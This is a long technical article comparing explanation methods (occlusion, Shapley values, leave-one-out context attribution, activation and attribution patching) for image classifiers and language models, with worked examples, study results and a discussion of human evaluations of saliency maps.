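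Occlusion and Shapley values can also rank regions differently. Suppose a face and stripes together add 6 points, but only when both are visible, and a tail adds 4 points by itself. Occlusion ranks the tail last, with scores of 6 for the face, 6 for the stripes and 4 for the tail, but the Shapley values are 3, 3 and 4, so the tail ranks first.

Computing exact Shapley values for a 7 by 7 grid means testing all $2^{49}$ subsets of its regions, or about 563 trillion, which would take almost 18,000 years at a thousand per second. Testers therefore estimate the values by sampling random orders of the regions. A hundred orders take about 4,800 runs of the model, while an occlusion map of the same grid takes 50.

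Averaging over subsets also makes the choice of fill matter more, because the calculation hides half the photograph on average, while an occlusion run on this grid hides only 2% at a time. Sarpong and Commey point out that the Shapley values depend on how $v(S)$ treats missing regions. It can fill them from a fixed reference or average over what they probably contained, given the visible regions. These two methods give different Shapley values unless the regions are independent, and neighbouring parts of a photograph almost never are.

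### When the methods agree

For a linear model with a zero fill, none of these choices matters. If the score is $\sum_i w_i x_i + b$, occlusion and gradient times input both give input $i$ the value $w_i x_i$. Revealing input $i$ adds $w_i x_i$ to the score no matter which other inputs are visible, so its Shapley value is also $w_i x_i$.

If occlusion, Shapley values and gradient times input disagree when they use the same fill, the model therefore isn't linear over the range tested. A gap between occlusion and Shapley values is a sign of interaction between regions, while a gap between occlusion and gradient times input can also come from a curved response to a single region. For example, the score $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ isn't linear, but its inputs don't interact. With both inputs at 1, occlusion and Shapley values give each input 1, while gradient times input gives each 2.

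Explanation methods often disagree widely in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks where the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Nonlinearity doesn't account for all of this disagreement, since methods can also differ in their fills and in whether they multiply by the input.

### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues turned the problem into a test called Sensitivity-n. An attribution, meaning the list of importance values that a method assigns, satisfies Sensitivity-n if the values in every group of $n$ inputs add up to the effect of removing that group:

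$$\sum_{i \in S} R_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S}) \quad \text{for every } S \text{ with } n \text{ inputs}$$

Here $R_i$ is the value for input $i$, and $x_{\setminus S}$ is the image with the inputs in group $S$ set to zero. Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by definition when it hides one input at a time. Integrated Gradients satisfies the condition for the group of all inputs if it also uses zero as its reference.

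No list of values can satisfy every version of the test for the two small functions. When the score is the larger input, Sensitivity-1 requires the values 0 and 0, but Sensitivity-2 requires them to add up to 1. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compare all pass for every group size only if the model is linear. Their proof assumes that every nonlinear model has a pair of inputs whose separate drops don't add up to their joint drop. The sum of squares is a counterexample, and occlusion passes every version of the test on it. Occlusion passes every version only if the inputs don't interact, but the model doesn't have to be linear.

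Since exact equality is too strict for a real network, they measured correlation instead. For each image and group size, they drew 100 random groups and correlated the summed values with the actual changes in score, then averaged the results over a thousand images. This measure resembles faithfulness correlation but gives a separate result for each group size. Occlusion did best on the smallest groups, and in every experiment its correlation fell steadily as the groups grew. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods gave the same results and the correlation was nearly perfect for almost every group size, so that network behaved almost linearly.

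Ancona and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients and occlusion on a handwritten digit. Integrated Gradients gave high values to the empty middle of the digit, and occlusion did not. Removing pixels in the order given by occlusion lowered the score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the Integrated Gradients order lowered it more. They suggest that no single pixel in the middle mattered much while its neighbours remained, but that removing many of them took away evidence the network was using.

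### How often do trained classifiers have redundant evidence?

Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, searched photographs for regions that were each sufficient alone for ResNet-50's classification. A region counted if, with everything else covered in a plain colour, ResNet-50 still gave its original top answer with at least 90% of its original confidence. They found two or more such regions, with no overlap, in 1,871 of 3,923 ImageNet photographs (48%), and in 36% of photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, a later edition of the collection used in the Grad-CAM experiment.

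In a photograph that ResNet-50 labelled "racket", two sufficient regions included part of the racket, but a third showed only the tennis player's shorts. The network's confidence in the label was slightly higher for the shorts than for the other two regions. An occlusion map could easily miss the shorts, because the racket stays in view when they are hidden.

Even when two regions of an image are each sufficient for its label, hiding one can still change the label. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, prove that this couldn't happen if revealing more of a photograph never changed a correct label. Hiding an area could then change the label only if the area overlapped every sufficient region. Image classifiers don't meet this condition. ResNet-50 recognised a ladybug from a few pixels, but changed its answer to a young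 newt when a few more were revealed.

Kelly and Chockler also show how much evidence lies outside the smallest region sufficient to keep the label. Across three networks, that region covered about 4% of the image on average. It took about 53% of the image to reproduce the original confidence using pixels whose removal would also change the label.

The pattern differs between networks. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) divided each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs into 49 patches and searched for minimal sets of patches that preserved 90% of the network's confidence, this time allowing the sets to overlap. They then removed patches from each set and counted the smaller sets that still kept at least half the confidence.

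| Network | Sufficient sets per image | Patches per set | Smaller sets with at least half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |

VGG-19 and ResNet-50 resemble both small functions. The patches within a sufficient set act more like the inputs to a product, because confidence collapses when a few are missing, but separate sets act more like the inputs to a maximum, because another set can keep confidence high. Swin-T, a transformer, and ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network with design ideas from transformers, lose confidence more gradually, which is closer to adding up evidence.

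The last column exaggerates the contrast, because a set of 12 patches has over 4,000 smaller sets, so a few images can dominate the average. Two versions of ConvNeXt give a cleaner comparison. They differed only in how they rescaled their internal values, and they had the same number of sufficient sets, of almost the same size. Switching from layer normalisation, which rescales each image's values separately, to batch normalisation, which rescales each feature across many images, reduced the number of smaller sets from 3,090 to 673. The choice of normalisation, made before training, can therefore affect how much an occlusion map misses.

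These networks are from 2022 or earlier, but redundancy also appears in recent medical models. Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, studied a classifier that combines thousands of patches from a microscope slide. About 73% of the slides had at least two separate sets of up to eight patches that each preserved the prediction, while random sets of eight almost never did.

All these counts come from inputs with most of the image missing, so they share insertion curves' problem with unfamiliar inputs. They also measure whether evidence is sufficient, which differs from full redundancy. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) shows ImageNet scenes with several copies of an object, such as a basket of strawberries. Its search for the smallest sufficient region marked one or a few of the copies, while a method based on small changes to the input marked them all. Each strawberry apparently still affected the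 score, so occlusion would probably have understated its importance without reducing it to zero.

### Larger squares

A larger square can reveal redundancy if it covers both copies of the evidence. This is why small squares left the map of a large tennis ball blank and bigger ones didn't. In the larger-of-two example, covering both inputs with one square would produce the full drop of 1. But the map would attribute that drop to the whole square, including anything between the two inputs. For two cats 100 pixels apart, the square would have to hide more than a fifth of a 224 by 224 photograph, and the map would hardly show where the evidence is.

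*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) averages the drops over several sizes of square. This avoids relying on one size, but it shrinks any drop that appears only with the largest squares. With five sizes, a drop that appears at only one of them counts for a fifth of its value. Centring the squares on every pixel took about two hours per image for 60 versions of the networks.

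### What redundancy does to the rank correlation

A saliency map that finds redundant evidence will be penalised when it is compared with an occlusion map that misses that evidence. Suppose a photograph shows two tiger cats, and the model's score gains 6 points if at least one is visible. A sofa adds 1 point, a food bowl adds 0.5, a wall adds nothing and a dog subtracts 0.5. Hiding either cat alone leaves the score unchanged, so the occlusion map gives each cat zero, the same as the wall. If one saliency map marks both cats and another ranks them below the wall, the comparison penalises the first for marking the cats.

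| Patch | Drop when hidden | Shapley value | Map that marks the cats | Map that neglects them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left cat | 0 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Right cat | 0 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Sofa | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Food bowl | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Wall | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Dog | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Correlation with occlusion** | | | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| **Correlation with Shapley values** | | | 0.99 | 0.12 |

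The map that neglects the cats scores much better on the occlusion test, although hiding both cats would remove 6 of the 7 points. The other map would do better on a deletion curve, because its order hides both cats in the first two steps. Redundancy may therefore explain part of the low correlations that Selvaraju and colleagues found on PASCAL photographs, which often contain several objects of the same kind. Their averages can't show how much redundancy contributes.

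A zero on an occlusion map is ambiguous for the same reason. Covering the second dog in the DiFull test changed nothing because the dog had no connection to the score, so a map that marked it was wrong. Covering the second cat also changes nothing, but this is because the first cat is still visible, and a map that marks the second cat is informative. A tester has to hide both animals together to tell the two cases apart.

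Testing every pair is practical on a coarse grid, since 49 patches form 1,176 pairs. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) tested pairs of features in models that combine different kinds of input, such as images and text. Hiding the pairs that its method ranked as most redundant, or most dependent on each other, hurt performance more than hiding random pairs of similarly important features. But if the image had a third cat, hiding two would still leave one visible, and 49 patches form 18,424 groups of three.

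## Do the same checks work on language models?

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. Suppose someone gives it ten documents and a question, and wants to know which document the answer depended on. They can use almost the same occlusion test, removing one document and measuring how much less likely the same answer becomes.

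### Leave-one-out scores

This change in likelihood is the document's leave-one-out score. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define it as

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus \{s_i\})$$

Here $R$ is the model's response, $Q$ is the question, $C$ is the full set of passages and $s_i$ is the passage left out. In each run, the model recalculates the probability of the original response instead of writing a new one. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens.

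The logarithm keeps the scores of long responses readable. A model that gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.95 gives the whole response a probability of about 0.006, so differences between plain probabilities would be tiny. A difference between logarithms depends on the ratio of the probabilities. If leaving out a passage makes the response 100 times less likely, the score is 4.6, whether the probability fell from 0.8 to 0.008 or from 0.006 to 0.00006.

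### What a deletion leaves behind

Text can be any length, so the tester can delete a sentence and close the gap, whereas a hidden patch in a fixed-size photograph has to be filled with something. The shortened text usually resembles text that is common in the model's training data, and it contains nothing like the black squares that ResNet-50 classified as a crossword puzzle.

Deletion works best on self-contained pieces, such as articles from different sources. Smaller pieces depend on one another. If a text reads "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889. It was the world's tallest structure until 1930", deleting the first sentence leaves "it" without a referent or makes it refer to another building mentioned earlier. The first sentence's score then includes the damage to the second. Deleting a single word can be worse. Without "not", the sentence "The museum is not open on Mondays" is still grammatical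 but states the opposite, so the score measures the effect of a false claim rather than a missing one. Without "museum", the sentence is ungrammatical, and the input is out-of-distribution again.

Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, hide text without deleting it. The tokens stay in place, but no attention layer can read them, much like attention masking for image patches. The remaining tokens keep their original position numbers. Their version multiplies each weight in the transformer's usual average by a number $\chi_j$:

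$$o_t = \frac{\sum_j \chi_j\, e^{a_{tj}}\, u_j}{\sum_j \chi_j\, e^{a_{tj}}}$$

where $o_t$ is what token $t$ receives, $u_j$ is the information from token $j$, and $a_{tj}$ is its relevance to token $t$. A token with $\chi_j = 1$ is fully visible, one with $\chi_j = 0$ has no influence, and values in between fade it. S-LIME couldn't handle text because it had no way to partly fade a word, and this formula supplies one for transformers, although researchers haven't agreed on a standard version. Masking doesn't repair the grammar, though. In the Eiffel Tower example, "it" loses its referent either way.

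### Facts the model learned in training

A passage can support an answer and still score close to zero if the model learned the same fact in training. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a manual stating that a certain command works in an older version of a programming library. Deleting that passage may hardly change the answer. The two tiger cats pose the same redundancy problem, but here the second copy of the fact is in the model's weights, where the tester can't hide it.

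Trinh and colleagues built a dataset of 1,987 cybersecurity questions, each with six passages. Three passages came from documents they used to fine-tune the model, and three drew on other documents. They compared how four attribution methods, including AttriBoT, ranked the passages before and after fine-tuning. On Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, the overlap between the two rankings was 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical and the top places count most. Two random orderings of six passages would average a little over 0.3, so the rankings agreed only slightly more than expected by chance.

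They treat this instability as a failure, because the passage supports the answer regardless of what the model has learned. That is a sensible standard for someone who needs to verify the answer. But a leave-one-out score is meant to show what the response depends on, and fine-tuning changes that, so a faithful score should change too. A low score means the model didn't need the passage, but the passage may still be relevant.

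### Making the scores affordable

Scoring 100 passages takes 101 runs of the model, which can take far more compute than writing the response did. Using attention weights as importance scores would take much less, because every run produces them anyway. In 2019, Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights of small text classifiers with leave-one-out scores and argued that the weights were poor explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter disputed this the same year, partly because they disagreed about what should count as an explanation.

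Liu and colleagues later compared AttriBoT, their set of shortcuts for estimating leave-one-out scores, with other methods, including attention weights. They tested how closely each method matched the exact scores of two 2024 models, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion. On all three collections of questions and documents they tested with Llama, AttriBoT offered a better tradeoff between speed and accuracy than attention weights or gradient size.

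These models process text from left to right, so deleting a passage doesn't change the calculation for the text before it. The tester can store that calculation and reuse it with no loss of accuracy apart from rounding. This roughly halves the computation in theory and made scoring about 1.6 times faster in practice.

Another shortcut is to score whole paragraphs first, keep the highest-scoring ones, and then score only their sentences. Suppose a document has ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, and the tester keeps two paragraphs. The tester makes 10 deletions from the full text and 20 from a much shorter one, instead of 100 from the full text. This takes about 7.7 times less computation by Liu and colleagues' formula.

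The largest speedup comes from scoring the big model's response with a small model from the same family. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs, the 70-billion-parameter model's sentence scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those of an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 with those of a 1-billion-parameter model. Combining the shortcuts can make scoring more than 300 times faster than it is without them, and about 30 times faster than writing the response.

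Scoring paragraphs first works only if a paragraph's score reflects the scores of its sentences. Liu and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA and found a correlation of 0.97 between each paragraph's score and the sum of its sentences' scores. If two sentences in a paragraph stated the same fact, each might score zero while the paragraph scored highly, so the result suggests that such repetition is uncommon within these paragraphs, though it may still occur between them. Because this is a Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks, a few influential paragraphs could dominate it. It would also be high even if the sums were consistently half the paragraph scores.

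### Learning to predict the scores

A newer approach trains a predictor on leave-one-out scores, so that later explanations need no deletions. In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) built one for "System One models", language models adapted to choose from a fixed list of answers without writing any text. For 44,747 training questions, they removed each sentence or table row in turn and recorded how far the probability of the chosen answer fell. They then trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum, to predict those drops from the attention each piece received from the end of the prompt.

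Once trained, the probe adds 2–7% to the time the model takes to answer, while leave-one-out takes 33 to 36 times as long as the model and probe together. The probe's weights set how much each attention head counts, which may use attention more effectively than adding up all the heads equally.

However, Cheng and colleagues mainly tested whether the probe finds the passages that people marked as evidence. On 3,279 questions, its top choice matched this evidence more often than leave-one-out's did for 20 of 24 models. Because the probe predicts leave-one-out scores, it can't measure the effect of removing text more accurately than those scores do, so this is a gain in plausibility. The two methods were roughly tied on questions where removing a single piece of the document could change the model's answer substantially. The probe did better on other questions, including those where the document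 repeated the evidence or the model could answer without it.

It also found evidence for the correct answer when the model had answered wrongly. This evidence is useful for checking the answer, but a faithful explanation of a wrong answer would point to whatever misled the model. Cheng and colleagues say they want evidence relevant to the question, not the passages that influenced the model.

Liaw and colleagues stay with the leave-one-out scores themselves and estimate all of them together from a limited number of runs. Let $w_i = 1 - \chi_i$ be how far passage $i$ has faded, and let $\phi(w)$ be the log-probability of the response. Fading only passage $i$ completely gives

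$$\phi(e_i) = \phi(0) + \frac{\partial \phi}{\partial w_i}(0) + \frac{1}{2}\frac{\partial^2 \phi}{\partial w_i^2}(0) + \dots$$

where $e_i$ has a 1 for passage $i$ and a 0 for every other passage. A single backward pass gives the gradient term for every passage. Their method estimates the later terms by fading the passages in random combinations and measuring how the gradient changes. For an error of about $\varepsilon$, the number of runs grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ and doesn't depend on the number of passages. Ignoring a constant factor, an error of 0.01 takes about 215 runs, whether the prompt has 1,000 parts or 100,000. They also prove that no method with access to the same kinds of derivatives can do better by more than a constant factor.

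The guarantee requires the later terms to shrink quickly, a condition they call stability. They checked for stability on one prompt, using a small Llama model and 12 paragraphs, only one of which contained the answer. They measured that paragraph's effect exactly and used the estimates for the other 11, so they never tested the method on the most influential paragraph. With only 12 paragraphs, deleting each one in turn might also have been faster.

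### Replacing values inside the model

Leave-one-out scores measure how much each part of the input affects an answer, but researchers also want to know which parts of the model produce it. In a transformer, attention heads move information between tokens, and layers called MLPs process each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, from which the model calculates its scores for the next token.

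Activation patching is occlusion applied to one of these components. Take the prompt "Ben and Anna went to the shop. Ben gave a book to", which a good model continues with "Anna". A second prompt swaps the roles, so that Anna gives the book and the answer is "Ben". The tester runs both prompts and stores the internal values. The tester then reruns the first prompt with one component's value replaced by its value from the second. If the model's preference for "Anna" drops, the component carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. The measured effect is

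$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$$

where $a$ is the component's value on the first prompt, $a + \delta$ is its value on the second, and $M$ is the score, such as the raw score of "Anna" minus that of "Ben".

The second prompt serves as the fill, so the component gets a value it really takes on some input rather than an arbitrary constant such as zero. But the test can detect only what differs between the prompts. A component that carries only the word "shop" has the same value in both, so the test measures its effect as zero even if the model couldn't answer without it. Mixing values from two prompts can also produce a combination that no real text would, just as a patch from another photograph can clash with the rest of an image.

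Each component needs a run of its own, and a single layer can contain over 10,000 neurons. Attribution patching avoids those runs by using the gradient:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

This multiplies each number in the change $\delta$ by the gradient of the score with respect to that number and adds up the results. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component. The estimate is exact if the score changes at a constant rate as the component moves from one value to the other.

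### How closely do the estimates agree?

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) compared the estimates with real replacements in eight models released between 2019 and 2024, using 100 pairs of name prompts like the one above. They also tested their own method, RelP, which replaces the gradient with coefficients from LRP, the method that passes a score back through a network by fixed rules. The table shows Pearson correlations with activation patching for five of the models.

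| Model | Attribution patching: residual stream | Attribution patching: attention | Attribution patching: MLP | RelP: residual stream | RelP: attention | RelP: MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.753 | 0.979 | 0.195 | 0.968 | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.740 | 0.461 | 0.006 | 0.853 | 0.965 | 0.956 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.695 | 0.879 | 0.501 | 0.874 | 0.903 | 0.948 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.391 | 0.942 | 0.910 | 0.769 | 0.956 | 0.952 |
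| Qwen2-7B | 0.230 | 0.395 | 0.471 | 0.549 | 0.569 | 0.622 |

Attribution patching worked well for the attention outputs of most models but failed for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the Pearson correlation was 0.006. A few very wrong estimates could account for much of that low figure, because large values can dominate a Pearson correlation. In GPT-2 Small, for instance, the estimates were especially poor for the first MLP layer. RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across all eight models. It was weakest on Qwen2-7B, the largest model, so its near-perfect results on small models may not carry over to larger ones.

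RelP's rules treat some of the nonlinear steps in the calculation as constants, so it effectively uses the gradient of a simplified model. This makes its coefficients less accurate for vanishingly small changes but better at predicting the effect of a full replacement. An explanation can therefore become more faithful to the intervention being tested while becoming less accurate locally.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found that the accuracy of attribution patching also differed widely between two models that generate robot movements from camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instructions in five ways, such as replacing a word with a synonym, reversing a direction or deleting the instruction. They then used attribution patching to estimate how much each layer of the movement-generating part contributed to the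 change, and checked the estimates with exact replacements in some of the layers.

For the model GR00T N1.7, the Pearson correlation was 0.946 and the rank correlation was 0.972. For π0.5, they were 0.089 and 0.097, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Reversed directions caused the worst errors in π0.5. In four layers, the estimate was close to zero or slightly positive, while the exact replacement had a clearly negative effect. Leaving out the reversed directions raised the rank correlation only to 0.251.

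The contrast may come from how the instruction enters the movement-generating part of each model, but the models also differ in other ways. Attribution patching looked trustworthy on GR00T N1.7 but not on π0.5, so testing only one of them would have given a misleading picture of the method.

### A large contribution and a small effect

An exact breakdown of a reward model's rating can still fail to predict how the rating changes when a component's output is replaced. A reward model rates the responses of other language models, and developers use the ratings in training. Its last step computes the rating as a weighted sum of the final residual stream. Since the residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, the rating splits exactly into one contribution per component, plus constants that don't affect comparisons between responses.

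*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared the sizes of these contributions with the effects of activation patching across 64 attention and MLP layers in each of two reward models. The second prompt in each test was a worse response to the same question. These contributions aren't gradient estimates, so the comparison doesn't test attribution patching itself. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Quality that the responses differ in | Skywork | ArmoRM |
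|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |

Four of the six are negative, and three of those are significant at the 5% level. Each comes from a single pair of responses, so the exact values mean little, but none of them supports using contributions to predict replacement effects.

On Skywork's helpfulness example, the last MLP layer made the largest direct contribution, 5.60 points, but replacing it had almost no effect. Replacing the first MLP layer changed the rating by 30.31 points. The first layer's output affects the rating mostly through the later layers that use it, and a list of direct contributions leaves out this indirect effect.

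Nadaf suggests that replacing a late layer has little effect because parallel pathways compensate. That can't be the whole explanation for the last layer, because no later layer could compensate for it. Perhaps the last layer contributed about the same amount to both responses, so swapping its values would change little. Measuring its contribution and replacing it would then give different results for the same reason that a component carrying the word "shop" scores zero.

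### Why the gradient estimates go wrong

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, separate the error of attribution patching into two parts:

$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{T} H \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the component's value changes. $\Phi$ is the remainder, which shrinks with the cube of the size of $\delta$. If the score curves as the value moves from $a$ towards $a + \delta$, the gradient at $a$ gives the wrong estimate of its total change.

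The curvature could come from the component itself or from the layers after it. Some earlier corrections used only the component's own activation function, the nonlinear step that produces its output. Zhang and Wang measured the curvature of this step (local curvature) and of the whole remaining calculation for individual neurons in three model families. The curvature of the whole remaining calculation was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimates with local curvature produced errors above 750%, larger than the errors without any correction. Most of the error therefore comes from how later layers respond to the changed value.

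To correct this, they calculate the quadratic term for the whole network and add it to the estimate, which takes one additional backward pass per component. When $\delta$ is large, the correction can overshoot, so they also split the change into $K$ equal steps and apply the correction at each step. The remaining error falls in proportion to $1/K^2$.

A made-up score shows both outcomes. Suppose the score is $1 - e^{-a}$, which rises quickly and then levels off, and $a$ starts at 0.

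| Change in $a$ | True effect | Gradient estimate | With one correction | With five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.628 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 3 | −1.5 | 0.885 |

One correction removes most of the error for the smaller change. For the larger change, one correction gives an estimate that has the wrong sign and is further from the true value than the plain gradient's estimate, but five steps bring it close.

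The same thing happened in real models. Zhang and Wang took the five components with the largest true effects and expressed the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | With one correction | With five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
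| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction works well for the name task in GPT-2 and Llama, but it barely helps when the model has to recall a fact. In the five models tested on facts, errors of 32% to 64% remained after five steps. Averaging the gradient at ten points along the way, as Integrated Gradients does, left similar errors in the three models tested with that method. With enough points, the average would equal the true effect, so the score probably changes too abruptly for ten points to capture.

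Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, which compares the correction with the original estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{T} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}$$

A value near zero means the curvature hardly matters, and a value near 1 means the correction is as large as the estimate. In the made-up example, the value is 0.5 for the smaller change and 1.5 for the larger. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large.

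One attention head in GPT-2 shows why such a warning is useful. The head had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang report that correcting only the flagged components gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. This seems unlikely to save work with a single correction, because calculating $\tilde{R}$ already involves computing the correction for its numerator. Flagging makes more sense for deciding where to use the five-step version or an exact replacement.

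### When can a gradient stand in for removal?

These results are a reason to check any gradient map against a removal test before using it as a substitute that takes less compute. Grad-CAM's weak correlation with occlusion maps on images has parallels in transformers, where agreement ranges from almost perfect to none, and a good result on one model is weak evidence about the next. The check has to use the same model, task and kind of replacement as the explanation.

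The usual check is to replace the components with the largest estimated effects and compare the measured effects with the estimates. This corrects the estimates for those components, but it can't find an important component whose gradient estimate ranked too low, like the GPT-2 head in 27th place. It can also be misleading about the errors in the remaining estimates.

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) tested a way around this problem in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. Their method, Guided-AP, makes 256 exact replacements in each MLP layer. It uses some on a sample of components with large, medium and small estimates, and the rest on the components with the largest estimates. It adds the sample's median error to every estimate it hasn't checked. This helps because many errors on a single prompt have the same sign.

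On Gemma-2-9B, a 2024 model with 14,336 neurons per layer, Guided-AP reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with spending the same time on the largest estimates alone. On Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the study, the reduction was 14–18%. The sample had to be representative. When the researchers instead took the median error from the components with the largest estimates, the average error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled on two of the Gemma tasks.

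Reusing corrections from earlier prompts was riskier. It cut the error in the components' average effects by 75–79% for questions about facts, but raised it by 52% for the name task on Qwen2.5-7B, probably because the earlier measurements had again covered mostly components with large estimates.

A tester with a gradient map of a photograph or a document could similarly remove a random sample of regions or passages as well as the highlighted ones, and compare the actual changes in the model's output with the map. If they disagree, the map can still suggest what to test next, but it shouldn't replace the test. Even perfect estimates would give the effect of only one replacement at a time, so two attention heads that do the same job could both score zero.

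## Do more faithful maps help people understand a model?

A removal test involves only a model and an explanation, so it can't show whether people learn anything from the explanation. Selvaraju and colleagues ran two experiments with paid online workers to test how well people could read Grad-CAM's maps.

### Naming the class and choosing the network

In their first experiment, Selvaraju and colleagues used PASCAL photographs that contained exactly two categories of labelled object. They made maps for one category at a time and asked 43 workers which of the two each map depicted. The experiment covered 90 image-category pairs and four explanation methods, with nine ratings per map. Workers named the right category 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation.

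Selvaraju and colleagues explain in their shorter paper that workers chose between the two categories in the photograph, so guessing would be right half the time. Each method received 810 ratings, but people who look at the same map tend to agree. If they always agreed, those ratings would amount to 90 independent observations, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Guided Grad-CAM would still be about two standard errors above guessing, but Guided Backpropagation's result could be due to chance, which makes sense for a method that draws nearly the same map for both classes.

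The second experiment compared VGG-16 with the less accurate AlexNet, using only photographs that both networks classified correctly. In each trial, workers (54 in total) saw one map from each network and rated which network seemed more reliable, from −2 to 2. Positive scores favoured VGG-16, with 1 meaning "slightly more reliable" and 2 meaning "clearly more reliable". The average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation.

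The workers preferred the more accurate network, VGG-16, even with Guided Backpropagation, whose maps had not helped them name the class. They may have been responding to how tidy VGG-16's maps looked. The experiment compared only one pair of networks, so it can't establish that more accurate networks generally produce better-looking maps.

The first task tests whether people can recognise a class from a map, and the second tests which model they prefer. Neither requires them to predict what the network will do with a new photograph. If someone outlined a dog by hand without running the network, participants would almost always name the right class. The outline would therefore score very well on the first task, although it contains no information about the network.

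Researchers still use both tasks. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people looked at photographs with at least two objects and tried to name the one that a saliency map was meant to explain. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), people tried to identify the most accurate of three networks from explanations of five photographs on which all three gave the same answers. The researchers had selected photographs where the more accurate networks had more reasonable explanations, so a participant could succeed just by choosing the network with the most plausible maps.

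### Agreement with human attention

Grad-CAM's correlation of 0.136 with maps of where people looked measures plausibility, because the network had no part in making the human maps.

When people are asked what colour a fire hydrant is, they look at the hydrant. A network might hardly use the picture and answer "red" mainly because that is a common answer to questions about hydrants. For that network, a map that highlighted the hydrant would match the human attention map but be unfaithful. A higher correlation with human attention could therefore mean that the network uses the parts of the picture that people look at, or that the explanation method tends to highlight objects.

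*There is More to Attention* (2025) measures correctness with insertion, deletion and average drop, and separately measures plausibility by agreement with human gaze. *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026) also measures plausibility. Its participants marked the parts of seven artworks that they thought relevant to a label such as "convex mirror", then ranked the maps from seven saliency methods.

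### Predicting the model's answer

A more demanding test is whether people can predict what a model will do. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 online workers for such experiments. Each participant studied five photographs with the network's answers and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted the network's answers for seven new photographs without any maps, and repeated the whole process twice. If maps had been shown during the predictions, they could have revealed the answers to participants who had learned nothing about how the network works.

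They define the usefulness of an explanation method after $K$ training photographs as

$$\text{Utility}_K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's answer, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who trained with maps, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is that of a person who trained on the same photographs without maps. A value of 1 means the maps made no difference. The formula doesn't include the correct label, so participants get credit for predicting the network's mistakes.

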